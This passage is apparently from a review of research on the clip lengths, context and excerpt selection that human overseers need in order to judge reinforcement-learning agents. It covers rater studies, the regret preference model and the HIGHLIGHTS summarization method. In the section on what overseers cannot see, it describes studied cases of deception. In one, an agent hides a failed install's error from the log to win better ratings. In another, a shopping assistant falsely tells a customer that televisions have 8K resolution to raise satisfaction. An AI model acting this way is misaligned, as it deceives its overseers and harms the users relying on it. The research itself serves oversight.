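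Christiano and colleagues' robot clips contained only 15 to 60 steps. Part of the gap may arise because the amount of movement in a step depends on the simulator's settings. But the two groups of raters also answered different questions. Christiano and colleagues' contractors had to say which Hopper moved further to the right, and a fraction of a hop is enough to show that. Kharyal and colleagues told their participants to give the lowest ratings to a robot that fell over immediately, higher ones to a robot that briefly tried to stand, higher still for a single hop, and the highest for several hops in a row. A clip must therefore be long enough to show several hops to receive the top rating.

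Results from the second robot in the study, an arm called Reacher, support this explanation. Its clips also had 50 steps, but 50 steps is a complete attempt for Reacher, so the participants could see whether the arm reached its target and stayed there. Agents trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings, so 50 steps were enough for Reacher but not for the other robot.

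The Hopper clips may have unintentionally made the raters' job easier. An attempt could end early when the robot failed, so many clips of poor behavior were shorter than 200 steps. A participant could have guessed the rating partly from how soon the video stopped. Christiano and colleagues avoided this kind of clue by removing early endings from their training tasks, because an early ending reveals something about the goal. In a test of clip length, a bad agent's clips need to last as long as a good agent's, or the researchers can't tell whether raters are judging the behavior or the duration.

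The participants found the work easy, rating their overall workload at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. The session took about an hour, including instructions and questionnaires. Each participant used between 4 and 12 different levels to rate the clips. Longer clips can't remove this disagreement, because it comes from people's standards rather than from what they saw.

### When the two clips are too alike

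The difficulty of a comparison also depends on which clips the overseer gets. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) grouped pairs of 1.5-second robot clips by the difference in total reward between the two clips. They then watched and labeled 60 pairs from each group themselves. Their choices matched the true reward less often as the difference shrank.

The human labelers knew the tasks well, so contractors might make more mistakes. With 60 pairs, each match rate is uncertain by about 10 percentage points. The experiment shows that close pairs cause errors, but all the clips had the same length, so it doesn't show whether more footage would help. That probably depends on why the difference is small. If one robot is slightly faster throughout, its lead after ten seconds is almost seven times its lead after 1.5 seconds, and a rater can see it more easily. If the only difference is a brief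 stumble, a longer clip only adds footage in which both robots look the same.

Training systems often ask people to compare the pairs of clips that are closest in quality. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and showed raters the pairs on which the models disagreed most, hoping these labels would teach the models more. Mu and colleagues show mathematically, under simplifying assumptions, that this rule favors pairs with similar total rewards. Raters then spend much of their time on the comparisons they are most likely to get wrong. Christiano and colleagues had already noticed that their rule did worse than choosing pairs at random on some tasks.

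To avoid this, Mu and colleagues first train the agent to behave in distinct ways, then choose pairs that are both informative and different in expected reward. They again did the labeling themselves in a second human test, and their choices matched the true reward more often on these pairs than on pairs chosen by other methods. An overseer who keeps getting near-identical clips may therefore gain more from a different selection rule than from longer clips.

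In their training runs, Mu and colleagues used a simulated judge that labels a pair at random when the total rewards of the two full trajectories differ by less than a set fraction of the recent average. With that fraction at 30%, the judge could tell apart only 24% to 36% of the pairs from the disagreement rule, depending on the task, and 29% to 48% of the pairs from the new rule. The judge's errors depend on the full trajectories, not on the 1.5-second clips, so it would guess just as often with half-second or ten-second clips. These runs therefore can't show which clip length suits a person.

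A judgment that disagrees with the true reward isn't always a mistake, either. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared robot clips, with each clip's total reward displayed above it as a tiebreaker. In comparisons like one the paper illustrates, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower total, because high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect to a person. More footage might only confirm that preference. Experiments that measure accuracy by the true reward count such answers as errors, even though the overseer may want the agent to learn human taste.

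### Labeling one second at a time

The strongest evidence for short segments with human labels comes from generated video. In *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) trained a model that turns text prompts into five-second videos. Usually, the model makes two videos independently from the same prompt and a person picks the better one. Wu and colleagues noticed that people often choose a nearly motionless video because it has fewer visible flaws, so training on their choices teaches the model to avoid movement.

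They changed how the videos were made, starting both videos in a pair from the same real video, partly covered with random noise, so that the two showed similar movement but differed in detail. They also had people compare the videos one second at a time, giving five labels instead of one. The table shows the results' scores from an automatic scoring system, where higher is better.

| Training labels | Match to prompt | Visual quality | Consistency over time | Amount of motion |
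|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | .770 | .192 | .354 | .680 |
| Whole videos, independent pairs | .867 | .371 | .636 | .535 |
| Whole videos, matched pairs | .843 | .341 | .602 | .652 |
| One-second segments, matched pairs | .863 | .376 | .632 | .680 |
| The same segment labels merged into one per video | .847 | .342 | .608 | .645 |
| Half as many segment labels | .806 | .305 | .589 | .655 |

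Training on one-second labels gave better results than training on whole-video labels on all four measures when both used matched pairs. Compared with the usual approach, it kept much more motion and did about equally well on everything else. People labeled 10,000 pairs second by second and 30,000 pairs as whole videos, so Wu and colleagues describe their method as needing a third of the data.

Wu and colleagues chose 10,000 pairs for segment labeling because labeling them one second at a time took about as long as labeling 30,000 pairs as whole videos. Each of the 10,000 pairs received five labels, for a total of 50,000, so each segment label took about 60% as long as a whole-video label. The illustrative model above predicts 33% (four seconds against twelve), which suggests that judging a one-second segment involves more than two seconds of fixed effort. Training on half as many segment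 labels, which presumably took about half the time, gave worse results than training on whole-video labels on every measure except motion.

Labeling segments helped because it showed which parts of a video were better or worse (credit assignment), not because people judged short segments more accurately. In more than 60% of the pairs, the first video was better in some seconds and the second was better in others. An annotator who gives such a pair a single label has to ignore one side or call a tie, and about two-thirds of the whole-video comparisons produced no winner. With labels for each second, over 80% of the pairs had at least one usable segment. Wu and colleagues also merged the labels for each pair into one by majority vote. If people judged short segments more accurately, the merged labels should have trained a better model than ordinary whole-video labels, but the results were almost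 the same.

Wu and colleagues also reversed one in five segment labels at random. Visual quality fell from .376 to .368, a much smaller loss than from discarding half the labels. At that error rate, the benefit of a clip length that doubled the number of labels would have outweighed the harm from the errors. Reversing two in five labels hurt every measure except motion more than discarding half did. Real errors from short clips would probably do more harm than random ones, because different raters tend to make the same errors.

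Unlike people, AI judges were more accurate on the short segments. OpenAI's o3 model agreed with human labels 70% of the time on one-second segments but only 53% on whole videos, little better than guessing. When it judged the segments separately and took a majority vote, it reached 71% on whole videos. This suggests that an overseer who uses an AI model to pre-screen clips should test which length works best for the model and for people separately.

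These results are hard to apply directly to agents. Matched videos line up second by second, but two attempts by an agent usually diverge, so a rater might end up comparing a robot that is reaching for a cup with one that is already pouring. A distorted hand in a video is also visible as soon as it appears, whereas an agent's bad decision may look fine until much later.

### A comparison that seems to be missing

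No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown people clips of different lengths and measured both how accurate they were and how long they took. The nearest match is *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), which includes 118 human preferences between recordings of a racing game, each 2,040 to 12,407 steps long. The paper measured how well a reward function's ranking of the recordings agreed with people's, using segments of 50 to 1,000 steps, and found that segments of 500 or more gave results comparable to full recordings. People judged only the full recordings, so the finding concerns how much footage a formula needs to reproduce their preferences. They might have chosen differently after seeing only 500 steps.

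In *STAIR* (2025), the researchers also labeled clips within the usual range, about one second long in one test and about two seconds in another. They chose the better clip in the first test and judged whether two clips showed the same stage of a task in the second, so the tests can't be used to compare clip lengths.

Simulated judges explain much of this gap. They are fast and free, and most methods papers need thousands of labels for each training run. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of research on learning from preferences between 2012 and 2024, which found that fewer than half of the proposed methods were tested with people other than the authors. Christiano and colleagues chose their clip length because people need time to orient themselves in each clip, but a program that reads off the true reward does not.

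The missing experiment wouldn't take much rater time. To detect a difference between 75% and 80% accuracy, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive and 20% risk of missing a real difference, researchers would need about 1,100 independent judgments at each clip length. Under the cost model, that is an hour and a half of work for 1.5-second clips and just under seven hours for ten-second clips. They would need more judgments if each rater judged many pairs, since one person's errors tend to be alike. They should also score every answer twice, once against the reward within the clip and once against how well the agent did over the whole attempt, because judgments of 1.5-second clips might do very well on the first score and poorly on the second.

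## What context a clip must carry

Two clips of the same length can differ greatly in how easy they are to judge. Christiano and colleagues used equally long clips for Qbert and other Atari games, but the Qbert clips may have confused raters. People often need to know things that a clip doesn't show, such as where the agent is supposed to go or what happens next. How much they need to know depends on whether they judge only the behavior in the clip or also its consequences.

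### Adding up rewards or judging decisions

Researchers usually model human preferences by assuming that people add up the reward within each clip, a sum called the partial return. Knox and colleagues instead proposed the regret preference model, in which people judge how far each action falls short of the best one available.

The two models can give different predictions. Suppose a delivery van on a grid loses 1 point per move, except that the move that reaches its destination earns 50. Two clips each start five moves from the destination and last two moves. In one the van drives toward the destination, and in the other it drives away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either.

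For the regret preference model, let V be the most the van could still earn from a given position. If R is the clip's partial return and every move has a predictable result, then

$$\text{regret} = V_{\text{start}} - (R + V_{\text{end}}).$$

Five moves from the destination, V is 46 (four moves at −1, then 50). The van that drives toward the destination ends three moves away, where V is 48, so its regret is 46 − (−2 + 48) = 0. The other van ends seven moves away, where V is 44, so its regret is 46 − (−2 + 44) = 4. It wasted two moves and needs two more to undo them. The difference in regret is 4, and the probability of preferring the first clip is the logistic function of 4, or 98%.

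Longer clips could also have settled the matter. If both clips ran until the vans arrived, and the second van turned around at once, their partial returns would be 46 and 42, and the partial-return model would also give 98%. Knox and colleagues point out that the two models always agree when moves have predictable results and both clips start in the same place and run to the end of the task. An overseer who can see the destination therefore learns as much from two moves as from complete runs of five and nine moves. But the regret preference model assumes perfect driving after the clip ends, and only more footage could show whether the second van would instead have kept driving away.

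The models also differ in how they account for luck. Suppose an agent can take 0 points for certain or gamble, with even odds of losing 10 points or winning a prize. Gambling is better on average if the prize is 11 points and worse if it is 9. An overseer who always prefers the higher reward ranks a win above the safe choice and the safe choice above a loss in both cases, so no number of her labels can show whether the agent should gamble. Under the regret preference model, she prefers the better choice even when it turns out badly, but she needs to know the odds, which a clip of one gamble doesn't show.

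Knox and colleagues tested the models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The participants learned the rules of a delivery game and drove the van themselves, including on the map shown in the clips they would later judge. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task or seemed inattentive, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

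The regret preference model predicted these choices better than the partial-return model, with an average penalty per label of 0.57 compared with 0.62 (lower is better, and guessing would score 0.69). The models typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 57% and 54% respectively, compared with 50% for guessing. The advantage is small, and neither model predicts individual choices well. The evidence is clearer among pairs with the same difference in partial return, where people still tended to choose the clip that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least .3.

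In training with 18 to 91 human preferences, the regret preference model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model, but with about 180 or more, both always did. However, the researchers had collected some of the pairs solely to help the partial-return model, and without them that model produced driving worse than random moves.

### Changing what labelers see, learn or hear

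If a training method assumes that people judge clips in a certain way, one option is to get people to judge that way. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They randomly assigned people to a control group, a group steered toward the partial return preference model, or a group steered toward the regret preference model.

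In the first experiment, the screen displayed each clip's partial return or its regret, but people weren't told to use the number. In the second, people learned to calculate partial return or regret, practiced with feedback and then labeled 50 pairs. The third repeated these lessons but tested people on a different game, with a spaceship and new rewards. The fourth changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups were asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making."

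The table shows how often people's choices matched each model, first in the control group and then in the group steered toward that model.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Match with partial return | Match with regret preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the number | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
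| Taught it in one game, tested in another | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Reworded the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In every control group, the regret preference model matched people's choices better than partial return did, so people evidently look beyond the clip without being asked to. They can learn to judge only by the score so far, but they don't fully agree that the path with the higher score is always better. People taught this rule in the second experiment rated their agreement with it at 4.2 on average, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), while those taught to compare the best possible final scores rated their rule at 6.3.

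In 2017, Christiano and colleagues told contractors to judge only events seen in the clip, but the contractors may still have looked ahead. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked people about "immediate outcomes", the match with partial return rose by only about ten points. Even that increase is uncertain, because two people who followed the wording exactly would produce a shift that large if the other seven ignored it, and the study's statistical tests treat every label as independent.

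Showing people each clip's regret raised the match between their choices and the regret preference model by 20 points, without adding any footage. Overseers usually can't be shown regret, because calculating it requires the true reward, which training is meant to discover. Some people may also have just picked the clip with the better number.

Teaching people about regret didn't help when they had to apply it to a new game. They found it harder to concentrate than people who had learned about partial return, and they rated themselves worse at working out the quantity they had been taught. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the mental effort, but also note that the control group already followed the regret preference model fairly closely, which left less room for improvement.

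Labels that fit a model better don't always train a better agent. In the second experiment, labels from people taught to use partial return led to comparatively poor driving. The researchers traced at least part of the problem to a lack of pairs in which one van reached the destination before the other clip ended. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of this kind improved the results.

### Clips from different stages of a task

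Robot tasks often have stages. To open a window, a robot arm first grasps the handle and then pulls it. *STAIR* argues that comparing clips from different stages wastes labels. In one example, the arm is closing a window in the first clip, and the window is already closed in the second. A preference for the second clip teaches the agent nothing about how to close the window.

The researchers themselves labeled 20 pairs of one-second clips for each of several tasks. All the clips came from a well-trained agent, and the researchers tended to prefer the clip from later in the task. This fits poorly with the regret preference model, under which people should be nearly indifferent because a skilled agent makes few mistakes at any stage. But the instructions may have encouraged the preference, because they described the target as a window that "slides horizontally to a clearly open position," which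 a clip from the end of the task is more likely to show.

If people always prefer later stages, most random comparisons reveal only the order of the stages. With ten equally common stages, only about one random pair in ten comes from the same stage and can show which way of doing that stage is better.

To find better pairs, *STAIR* learns a "temporal distance" between situations, which is small when the current agent can easily get from one to the other. It averages this distance over the four combinations of the clips' start and end points. It then favors pairs that have a small average distance and on which several reward models disagree. In a second human test, the researchers judged 50 pairs per task without knowing which method had chosen them. They judged both clips to be from the same stage more often in pairs chosen by *STAIR* than in those chosen by PEBBLE, an earlier method that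 here used disagreement alone.

*STAIR* also improved training results. On a door-opening task, agents trained on 500 labels succeeded 52% of the time with *STAIR* and 20% with PEBBLE, although results varied widely between runs. With 5,000 labels, the rates were 100% and 86%. The labels came from a program that added up the true rewards. It can compare a reach with a grasp as easily as two grasps, so the gain came from more informative pairs. People might benefit more because they would no longer have to weigh different stages against each other, but the training runs didn't test this.

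A clip's starting point can also reverse a judgment within a single stage. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car that scrapes a brick wall. The scrape is a good escape if the car was about to crash when the clip began, but a blunder if the car was on an open road. Someone watching a clip that begins at the moment of contact can't tell which happened.

One solution is to start both clips in the same situation. The starting values in the regret formula then cancel out, so the overseer doesn't need to know how promising the situation was. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) matched the start, goal and obstacles in each pair of robot navigation clips. Its dataset has 350 comparisons, with reasons for each preference such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path." Because every pair was matched, the results can't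 show how much the matching helped.

### What the overseer cannot see

A clip can also omit events from the period it covers. For example, ChatGPT users rate its answers without seeing the web pages it read. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what an agent learns when the overseer sees only part of what happened.

In the main example, an AI assistant tries to install software by typing commands, and the overseer reads the resulting log. The installation fails in both runs she compares. In one run the error message appears in the log, and in the other the assistant has redirected it so that the computer discards it. When the overseer sees no error, she can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install anything.

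A made-up example shows how judging from logs alone can reward an agent for hiding an error. Suppose an untouched computer is worth 0, an open failure −5 and a hidden failure −6, since the user also loses the error message. The overseer thinks there is an 80% chance that a clean log means an untouched computer and a 20% chance that it means a hidden failure. She therefore values the clean log at −1.2 and prefers it to the open failure 98% of the time. If she could see everything, she would prefer the open failure to the hidden one 73% of the time. To favor the open failure from the logs alone, she would have to be more than 83% sure that a clean log hides a failure.

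Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent appears to earn more reward than it does. They also describe overjustification, in which the agent gives up some reward to make a good impression, for example by cluttering its output with overly detailed logs. They prove that the agent must be doing at least one of the two if the same events always look the same to the overseer and training on unlimited comparisons still produces suboptimal behavior.

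The overseer therefore needs a different source of information, such as a check of whether the software runs. More labels or a longer excerpt from the same log wouldn't solve the problem, because the log doesn't contain the error message.

Knowing the agent's habits would also help. Lang and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaves could give correct feedback without observing anything. Real overseers don't know this, so the researchers also examined a training method that takes the overseer's beliefs into account. Given what she believes after each observation, the method can sometimes recover what she values. In other cases, several sets of values fit her feedback equally well, and the agent may still learn very bad behavior. Measuring a person's beliefs about everything she can't see would also be difficult.

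### Judging after the outcome

An overseer who doesn't know what happens after the clip has to guess. In the SP3O model, that guess could be wrong by a limited amount. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the agent can also influence the guess. A shopping assistant that exaggerates a product's merits makes the customer expect a good purchase, so a rating given at the end of the chat rewards the exaggeration.

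They tested this with a simulated shop in which the assistant knows the features of three products and the customer doesn't. The customer talks to the assistant, then buys one product or nothing. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks a required feature scores −1. For a suitable product, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scores 1.

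A large language model played the customer and supplied the training labels. In one condition, it judged the assistant right after the chat. In the other, it first received the outcome of the simulated purchase. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each task and trained smaller language models on them.

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the customer's actual score fell below zero, so customers would have done better on average buying nothing. With feedback after the outcome, both measures rose and the score ended above zero. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three had. The assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed two of them did, while the one trained on feedback after the outcome told the customer none did. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with restaurant recommendations and course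 advice. In their online study with human users, training with hindsight improved both actual results and satisfaction.

The outcomes can be simulated. The method does this without using the assistant's claims about the product, so the assistant can't improve its rating by distorting the simulation. A poor simulation can still mislead the overseer, but it doesn't reward the assistant for misleading her. The television case is easy to simulate because the product either has the feature or lacks it. Simulating the consequences of a change to a large program would be much harder.

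Outcomes are also a poor guide to decisions when luck matters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels to the delivery game that moved the van to a random tunnel elsewhere on the map. Entering one was the right decision only if the van was far from its destination, regardless of where it came out. When ten people were asked which path reflected better decision-making, their choices matched the regret preference model 61.2% of the time, compared with 65.9% for a control group asked only which path they preferred. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but there is no sign that the question made people discount luck.

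### When context can replace footage

Telling the overseer the agent's goal usually takes less time than providing other context, because she can learn it once and use it for every clip. A ten-minute lesson adds 12 seconds per label if she gives 50 labels, but only 0.6 seconds if she gives 1,000. In the van example, an overseer who knows the destination doesn't need to see the rest of the drive. Knowing the goal helps less when she can't tell which actions bring the agent closer to it, as a novice watching a chess game might not.

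Clips start in different situations, and explaining each one adds time to every label. In simulation, the system can restart an agent from a saved situation, so pairing clips that start alike saves most of that time. For recordings of ordinary use, the overseer may need to see a few earlier seconds or read a short description of what came before.

If a note about the outcome takes three seconds to read, it saves time over watching more footage whenever the outcome comes more than three seconds after the clip ends. A customer may discover what is wrong with a television days after the chat, but a note can describe it in one sentence. The note doesn't show which action caused the result, though. An overseer who knows that a run failed may mark down every clip from it, including those in which the agent acted well. For credit assignment, she may do better to judge the clip before reading the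 note, then judge it again afterward and record both judgments.

An overseer needs an independent record of anything the agent can hide from her view, and more footage from the same view can't replace that record. She also needs to know what the agent could see, or she may blame it for missing something that only she could see. For example, a van with a forward camera can't detect a roadblock around the next corner, even if the overseer can see it on her map.

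## User studies of which excerpts to show

An overseer deciding whether to trust an agent may have time to watch only a few clips from hundreds of hours of its behavior. Random clips represent the agent's usual behavior fairly, but many will be uninformative, such as a clip of a self-driving car sitting in traffic. Researchers have written programs that choose k clips of l steps each, and have tested whether these clips help people understand the agent.

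### Scoring the moments

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed showing the moments at which the agent's choice of action matters most. Their algorithm, also called HIGHLIGHTS, needs an agent that estimates how much reward it will go on to collect after each possible action. If Q(s, a) is that estimate for action a in situation s, the importance of the situation is

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a).$$

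The table gives made-up values for three moments in Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. A power pellet lets the player eat the ghosts for a short time.

| Moment | Values of the three possible moves | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 300, 298, 295 | 5 | 2 |
| Ghost close by | 280, 270, 40 | 240 | 10 |
| Power pellet within reach | 420, 330, 300 | 120 | 90 |

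With room for two clips, HIGHLIGHTS would show the ghost and the power pellet. It runs the agent through several games and scores each situation's importance as it comes up. Once it has k moments, it replaces the lowest-scoring one whenever a new moment scores higher. Each chosen moment becomes a clip of l steps, including steps from before and after it. In the Pac-Man study, the algorithm skipped the 50 steps after each chosen moment to keep clips from overlapping, so it could miss a more important moment in that gap.

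If the top moments resemble one another, the viewer may see five versions of the same escape. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new situation only with the most similar one already in the summary. Suppose the agent meets another ghost in almost the same spot, and this encounter scores 200. HIGHLIGHTS would replace the power pellet (120) with it. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would compare it with the first ghost encounter (240), leave it out because its score is lower, and keep the pellet.

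The score also depends on the value of the worst action, which a competent agent would never take. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) used a later version that subtracts the value of the second-best action instead. By that measure, the power pellet is the most important of the three moments, because the agent has two good ways to escape the ghost, which lowers that moment's score.

### Picking the better Pac-Man player

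Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and the agents then averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Each summary had five clips of 40 steps, with the score hidden. In the first experiment, 40 people looked at pairs of agents and chose the one they would want to play for them, earning ten cents for each correct choice. They compared every pair three times, once each with HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips, and clips from the start of the agent's play, which show what a person would see by watching until time ran out.

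The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with the opening clips. For example, if people were right half the time with random clips, they would be right about 70% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. When each pair of agents was analyzed separately, the advantage over random clips was significant only for the pair trained for 400 and 2,000 games. The opening clips misled people most about the easiest pair, possibly because the best agent took more risks early on.

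In a second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips on all three pairs. On the hardest pair, the two weaker agents, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV raised the odds of a correct choice about fourfold compared with HIGHLIGHTS. Many people explained this choice by saying that a ghost caught the weaker of the two in one clip. The stronger agent must sometimes get caught too, so another set of clips might have led them to the opposite choice. Random clips varied from person to person, but everyone seems to have watched the same HIGHLIGHTS clips of each agent, so recruiting more people wouldn't show how well the method works with a different set.

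Viewers also could barely tell whether their clips were good enough. In the first experiment, they judged the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games more accurately from HIGHLIGHTS clips than from random ones, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see a short summary don't know what it leaves out.

### When two agents look alike

HIGHLIGHTS chooses clips for each agent separately. Amitai and Amir point out that the same situations may be important for two good agents, and both may act the same way in them, so their summaries look alike even if the agents differ elsewhere. In their DISAGREEMENTS method, one agent plays while the program checks at every step what the other would do. When the two choose different actions, the program lets the second agent continue alone for a few steps, then returns it to the point where they disagreed. Afterward the agents swap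 roles, because the one in control determines which situations come up.

Many disagreements are trivial, such as whether to overtake a car on the left or the right, so the program scores each one by where the two paths end. For each endpoint, it adds the two agents' value estimates, which are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is the difference between the two totals. If one endpoint is valued at 0.9 and 0.8 and the other at 0.3 and 0.4, the disagreement scores 1.7 − 0.7 = 1.

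Amitai and Amir tested the method on Frogger, a game in which the player guides frogs across a road and a river. Their three agents averaged 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. Each of 74 people watched videos made with one method and picked the better agent in each of three pairs. Those who saw disagreements did significantly better on all three. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips often thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed its frog hopping back and forth between logs. Extra footage may explain part of the improvement, since the disagreement videos showed each agent in ten clips instead of five.

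The results were weaker in a second experiment, in which 45 people judged which of two simulated cars showed more of a trait, such as keeping its distance. Disagreement clips helped significantly with one pair of cars, mainly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. For the other pair, neither method did significantly better. Disagreement clips also can't show how often two agents differ, because a pair that disagrees once in 1,000 steps could produce five clips much like those of a pair that disagrees constantly.

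### Good, bad and ordinary moments

*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) compared 11 ways of choosing clips, again with three Frogger agents. One played well and reached level 4.6 on average. Another could see cars from so far away that it became too cautious and reached level 2. The third had been penalized so heavily for falling into the river that it never tried to cross and stayed on level 1.

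The researchers recruited 82 people and analyzed the answers of 77. Each person saw clips from six of the 11 methods, with the three agents side by side. Most methods used four clips per agent, each about five seconds long. People rated whether each agent could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help, and marked where on the screen it needed practice.

The table shows how far their answers were from the agents' actual performance, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (as different as possible). The first two columns of scores are for answers about how the three agents compare, and the last is for answers about the overcautious agent alone.

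| Clips shown | Can reach advanced levels | Needs help | Where the overcautious agent needs practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best moments | .28 | .03 | .47 |
| Worst moments | .51 | .53 | .08 |
| Common situations | .00 | .73 | .16 |
| Rare situations | .92 | .03 | .75 |
| Half best, half worst | .10 | .04 | .03 |
| Half common, half rare | .06 | .06 | .04 |
| One clip of each of six kinds | .52 | .24 | .15 |
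| One run from a bad position to a good one | .12 | .02 | .32 |

Clips of the worst moments made all the agents look similarly bad. Clips of the best moments let people compare the agents reasonably well but didn't show where the overcautious one had trouble. Combining opposite extremes worked well for all three questions. Each method's scores come from only about 42 people, so small differences between methods mean little.

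More variety didn't always help. People who saw one clip of each of six kinds had more footage but judged poorly and were the least confident. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that the variety confused them. Half of those clips also showed rare situations or moments when the agent was unsure what to do. A single run of up to 80 steps, roughly as much footage as four ordinary 21-step clips, let people compare the agents about as well as the mixtures did.

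Sequeira and Gervasio used a questionable standard to score people's judgments of where an agent needs practice. They counted the places where each agent died but left out lives lost by running out of moves, which accounted for 70% of the overcautious agent's losses. The agent that avoided the river never died there, so people scored lower for correctly saying it needed practice on the river.

### How viewers fill the gaps

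Viewers who see only excerpts have to guess what the agent would do in other situations. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) tested two accounts of how viewers do this. Under imitation, viewers expect the agent to repeat what it did in the most similar situation they have seen. Under goal inference, they work out what the agent is trying to achieve and expect it to act accordingly. For each account, the researchers wrote a program that makes predictions that way, then chose examples that would help the program predict the agent's other actions.

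Each of 147 people then saw one kind of example and predicted nine more of the agent's actions. In one task, the agent chose drugs based on a patient's blood tests. In the other, it moved around a grid where each color of square had its own reward or penalty.

In the drug task, 78% of people described using imitation. Those who saw the examples chosen for imitation got 45% of their predictions right, compared with 33% for those who saw the other examples and 25% for guessing. In the grid task, people did about equally well with the two kinds of example, getting 38% and 37% right, compared with 20% for guessing. How people reasoned seemed to matter more. The 20 who described inferring a goal got 66% right, while the 11 who described imitation got 27%.

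The examples contained more information than people used. When given examples suited to their way of extrapolating, the programs got 67% to 100% of the same predictions right. Some people based their predictions on the agent's position on the screen, although the instructions said that only the colors mattered.

These results also bear on whether to show many short excerpts or fewer long ones. Both summaries in the drug task had 12 steps, but the one for imitation used 12 separate steps and the one for goal inference used four runs of three. Separate steps worked better in this task, presumably because most people looked for a similar case to copy. However, the two summaries also showed different situations, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of excerpt length.

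### Written summaries instead of clips

A program can also describe the patterns so that viewers don't have to find them. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, developed SySLLM, a system that turns an agent's observations and actions into text. For their user study, they gave a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, the text of 50 attempts by each of three agents to unlock a door in a small grid world. The model writes several summaries, and the system picks one that is neither the most generic nor the most unusual.

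In the study, 192 people watched two minutes of an agent's behavior, then rated a written summary and a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video summary of the same agent. Of these, 75.5% preferred the written summary. But when people had to match a summary to one of three agents shown in 20-second videos, those given the written summary did no better than those given the video summary. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the small differences favored one format for two of the agents and the other format for the third. For one agent, readers were significantly more confident than viewers but not significantly more accurate.

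Some participants liked the text summaries because they explained why the agent made odd turns. The language model had only descriptions of what the agent saw and did, so any reason it gave was a guess. In a separate check, graduate students who work on such agents judged about 84% of the summaries' claims to be correct, with partial matches counting as half. All of the students rejected a claim that one agent often checked for walls.

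Text summaries can also give averages, which a handful of clips can't. One summary said an agent usually took 15 to 25 steps per attempt, and the true average was about 20. It also described the agent's rewards as near-maximal, although the agent failed to unlock the door in 7% of test attempts.

Information about frequency is useful for judging teams as well. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026), 20 people answered questions about which agents would do which tasks, and in what order. They got 4.25 of 6 questions right with a display of the team's three most common plans and how often each occurred, compared with 3.1 using a separate flowchart for each agent. Separate views can hide coordination. Suppose two robots each go to the east fire 40% of the time and to each of two other fires 30% of the time, but never go east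 together. Showing each robot's most likely choice would suggest that both go east. The study didn't include video clips, so it didn't test whether the combined display is better than watching the team.

### Extremes and blind spots

The main objection to choosing clips by importance is that viewers may mistake extreme moments for typical ones. If an agent makes a disastrous blunder in one of 50 games and that blunder becomes one of five clips, 20% of the clips show a blunder, though only 2% of the games contained one. Searching 5,000 games would make the five clips even less typical, because the moments ranked most important would be more extreme.

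The unrepresentativeness of selected clips matters less for choosing between agents. In the Pac-Man experiments, people were better at picking the agent with the higher average score when they watched selected clips rather than random ones. To help people judge an agent's overall performance, Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding performance figures and a short explanation of what the clips show, but they didn't test either. An overseer could also split her viewing time between selected clips, to look for weaknesses, and random ones, to estimate how common those weaknesses are.

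Mistakes in the agent's own value estimates are harder to correct for. The Pac-Man agent in the table gave one move near the ghost a much lower value than the others. An agent that hadn't learned to avoid ghosts might value all three moves between 270 and 280, so the situation would score 10 instead of 240. HIGHLIGHTS would then probably leave out the moment that reveals the agent's weakness. Amir and Amir suggest combining importance scores from several agents. DISAGREEMENTS already uses two agents' estimates, so an agent that avoids ghosts could expose one that doesn't. If both have the same weakness, however, they may make the same mistake and never disagree.

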